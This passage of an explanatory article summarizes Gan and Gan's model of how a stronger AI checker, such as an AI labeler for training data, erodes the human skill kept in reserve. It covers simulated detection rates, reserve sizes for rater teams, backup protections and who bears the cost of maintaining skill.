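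3. Skill fades and costs money to maintain, because people who practice are doing slowly what the AI could do quickly. The organization weighs this cost against the harm from missed errors. With a better checker it gets less for its money, so it pays for less practice and training.
4. When the checker fails, the organization has only the skill it kept.

Their formula shows how strong the effect in the second step can be. For people with a skill of 2.46, a baseline of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, one more unit of skill raises the share of errors they catch from 50 to 61 percent without a checker. The increase is from 72 to 79 percent with a weak checker, worth 2.25, and from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a strong one, worth 16. An organization that looked only at ordinary days would conclude that the extra training had been a waste.

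Gan and Gan then simulated organizations with three different checkers. Each checker worked long enough for the organization's skill to settle, and then failed.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught, checker working | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
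| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from measurements of a real team. In the model, skill that nobody renews shrinks by 15 percent per period, and the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, mostly in long stretches. In the bottom row, people catch 21.5 percent of errors when the checker fails, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would catch.

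The organization with the strong checker accepts worse performance when the checker fails in return for better performance overall. It does so knowing that skill fades, and it bears the full consequences of every missed error. Over a long history of working and failed periods, it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organization with the weak checker. During the failures, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent.

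The result assumes that, while the checker is working, people add evidence it lacks. If their skill mattered only after a failure, a better checker would not by itself make that skill less valuable. The result also may not hold for tools that make expert interpretation more valuable, since improving such a tool could lead an organization to keep more skill.

When an organization tolerates very few false alarms, below about 2.3 percent, a better checker can instead make human skill more valuable. This happens in the range where people catch fewer than half of the errors and each new piece of evidence helps more than the last. But Gan and Gan prove that improving the checker still reduces spending on skill if the checker, with only the baseline evidence, already catches at least half of the errors. A good AI labeler would probably meet that condition.

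For training feedback, the most doubtful assumption is that people and AI make errors independently. Google's unaided raters did worse on the sentences that the AI had misjudged, so people and AI make some of the same mistakes. People therefore add less than the formula implies, both before and after a failure. The model also needs a correct answer to count errors against, which many preference comparisons lack.

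In the model, everyone also notices any failure. If a labeler has been misjudging a whole class of answers without anyone noticing, the model applies only once staff discover this and people take over that class. To speed up that discovery, Gan and Gan suggest regularly retesting the checker itself on new cases from current work.

### How large a reserve a labeling team needs

A developer might plan to do without practice and retrain people when it needs them. Gan and Gan work out what is wrong with this plan when training takes time. Suppose a team needs a skill of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and gets nothing from new training until four periods after the trouble begins. A team that starts at exactly 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before any help arrives. To have a skill of 1 left at the end, it must start with

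1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If a team keeps a share q of its skill each period and training needs L periods to take effect, the team must start with 1/q^(L−1) times the skill it needs.

For a labeling team, skill can again be defined as the part of d′² above the baseline of 0.25. Suppose the developer wants unaided reviewers to catch 70 percent of bad labels with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, which takes a skill of about 4.46. A team that tests exactly at that target would be catching only about 59 percent by the last period before the new training counts. To stay at or above 70 percent throughout, the team must start with a skill of 6.11, which means catching about 81 percent.

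The same arithmetic applies to the number of raters. Suppose the developer needs 50 competent raters in an emergency, a tenth of them leave every month, and someone hired when the trouble starts is ready four months later. The developer must start with 69 raters, because departures will reduce them to about 62 after one month, 56 after two and 50 after three. If five trainees are already due to finish each month, however, it can start with 50, or 19 fewer, because the trainees replace the raters who leave.

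Nobody has measured how fast raters lose their judgment, so the 10 percent is hypothetical. The calculation also assumes that people gain nothing from the emergency work. That may hold for an operator with a few minutes to act, but raters who take over thousands of cases would be practicing all day. If they regain their judgment as quickly as Google's raters seemed to learn, the developer needs a much smaller reserve. The full reserve makes more sense for supervising staff, who may need months to learn how a model's labels usually go wrong.

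### Protection that needs fewer skilled people

Gan and Gan do not argue for giving people as much of the work as possible. An organization may need little or no human reserve if it has another form of protection that is available in time. They describe several:

- **A second checker.** A developer could keep another AI labeler, preferably from a different family of models, to take over from the first. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. A second model that relies on the same faulty reference material will approve the same errors.
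- **Delay.** The developer can put off using the doubtful labels until it has repaired the labeler or found outside experts.
- **Suspension.** It can stop the training run, or withdraw a model it has already released.
- **More false alarms.** Reviewers can flag anything that looks suspicious. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent lifts detection at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organization with the strong checker.

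The last of these may suit preference data particularly well. Skywork left out about a third of the pairs it collected, and a developer with that much data could discard every flagged pair without losing much, even if some of them were good. The main danger is that the flags cluster on one subject and the model learns too little about it.

None of these measures helps until somebody notices the fault, so a developer that relies on them still needs people who can recognize bad labels.

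### Who would pay

In Gan and Gan's simulation, it is fairly cheap to require an organization to always keep enough skill to catch half of the errors if its checker fails. With the weak and intermediate checkers, this costs nothing extra because the organization would keep that much skill anyway. With the strong checker, it adds about 15 percent to the combined cost of maintaining skill and suffering errors, but the total is still less than half of what the organization with the weak checker pays. On these figures, a developer that saves a great deal by adopting a better labeler could pay for the practice with a small part of the savings.

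An organization may choose not to maintain the skill if it bears only part of the harm from its errors. In the simulation, an organization that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps far less skill than one that bears all of it. With the intermediate checker, the first catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, and the second catches 50 percent. An AI developer probably falls between the two. It loses customers and reputation when a model turns out badly, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, but users bear much of the harm from wrong medical advice or insecure code.

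The record in aviation is not encouraging for voluntary programs. Airlines have an interest in avoiding crashes, yet most of those the auditors visited did not know how much their pilots flew by hand. Practice costs money every month but helps only in a failure that may never happen. Reactor operators, by contrast, get their hours because they lose active status without them.

Gan and Gan's survey of the law includes no comparable rule for raters. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. These duties concern systems in use, so they may not cover a team that labels training data.
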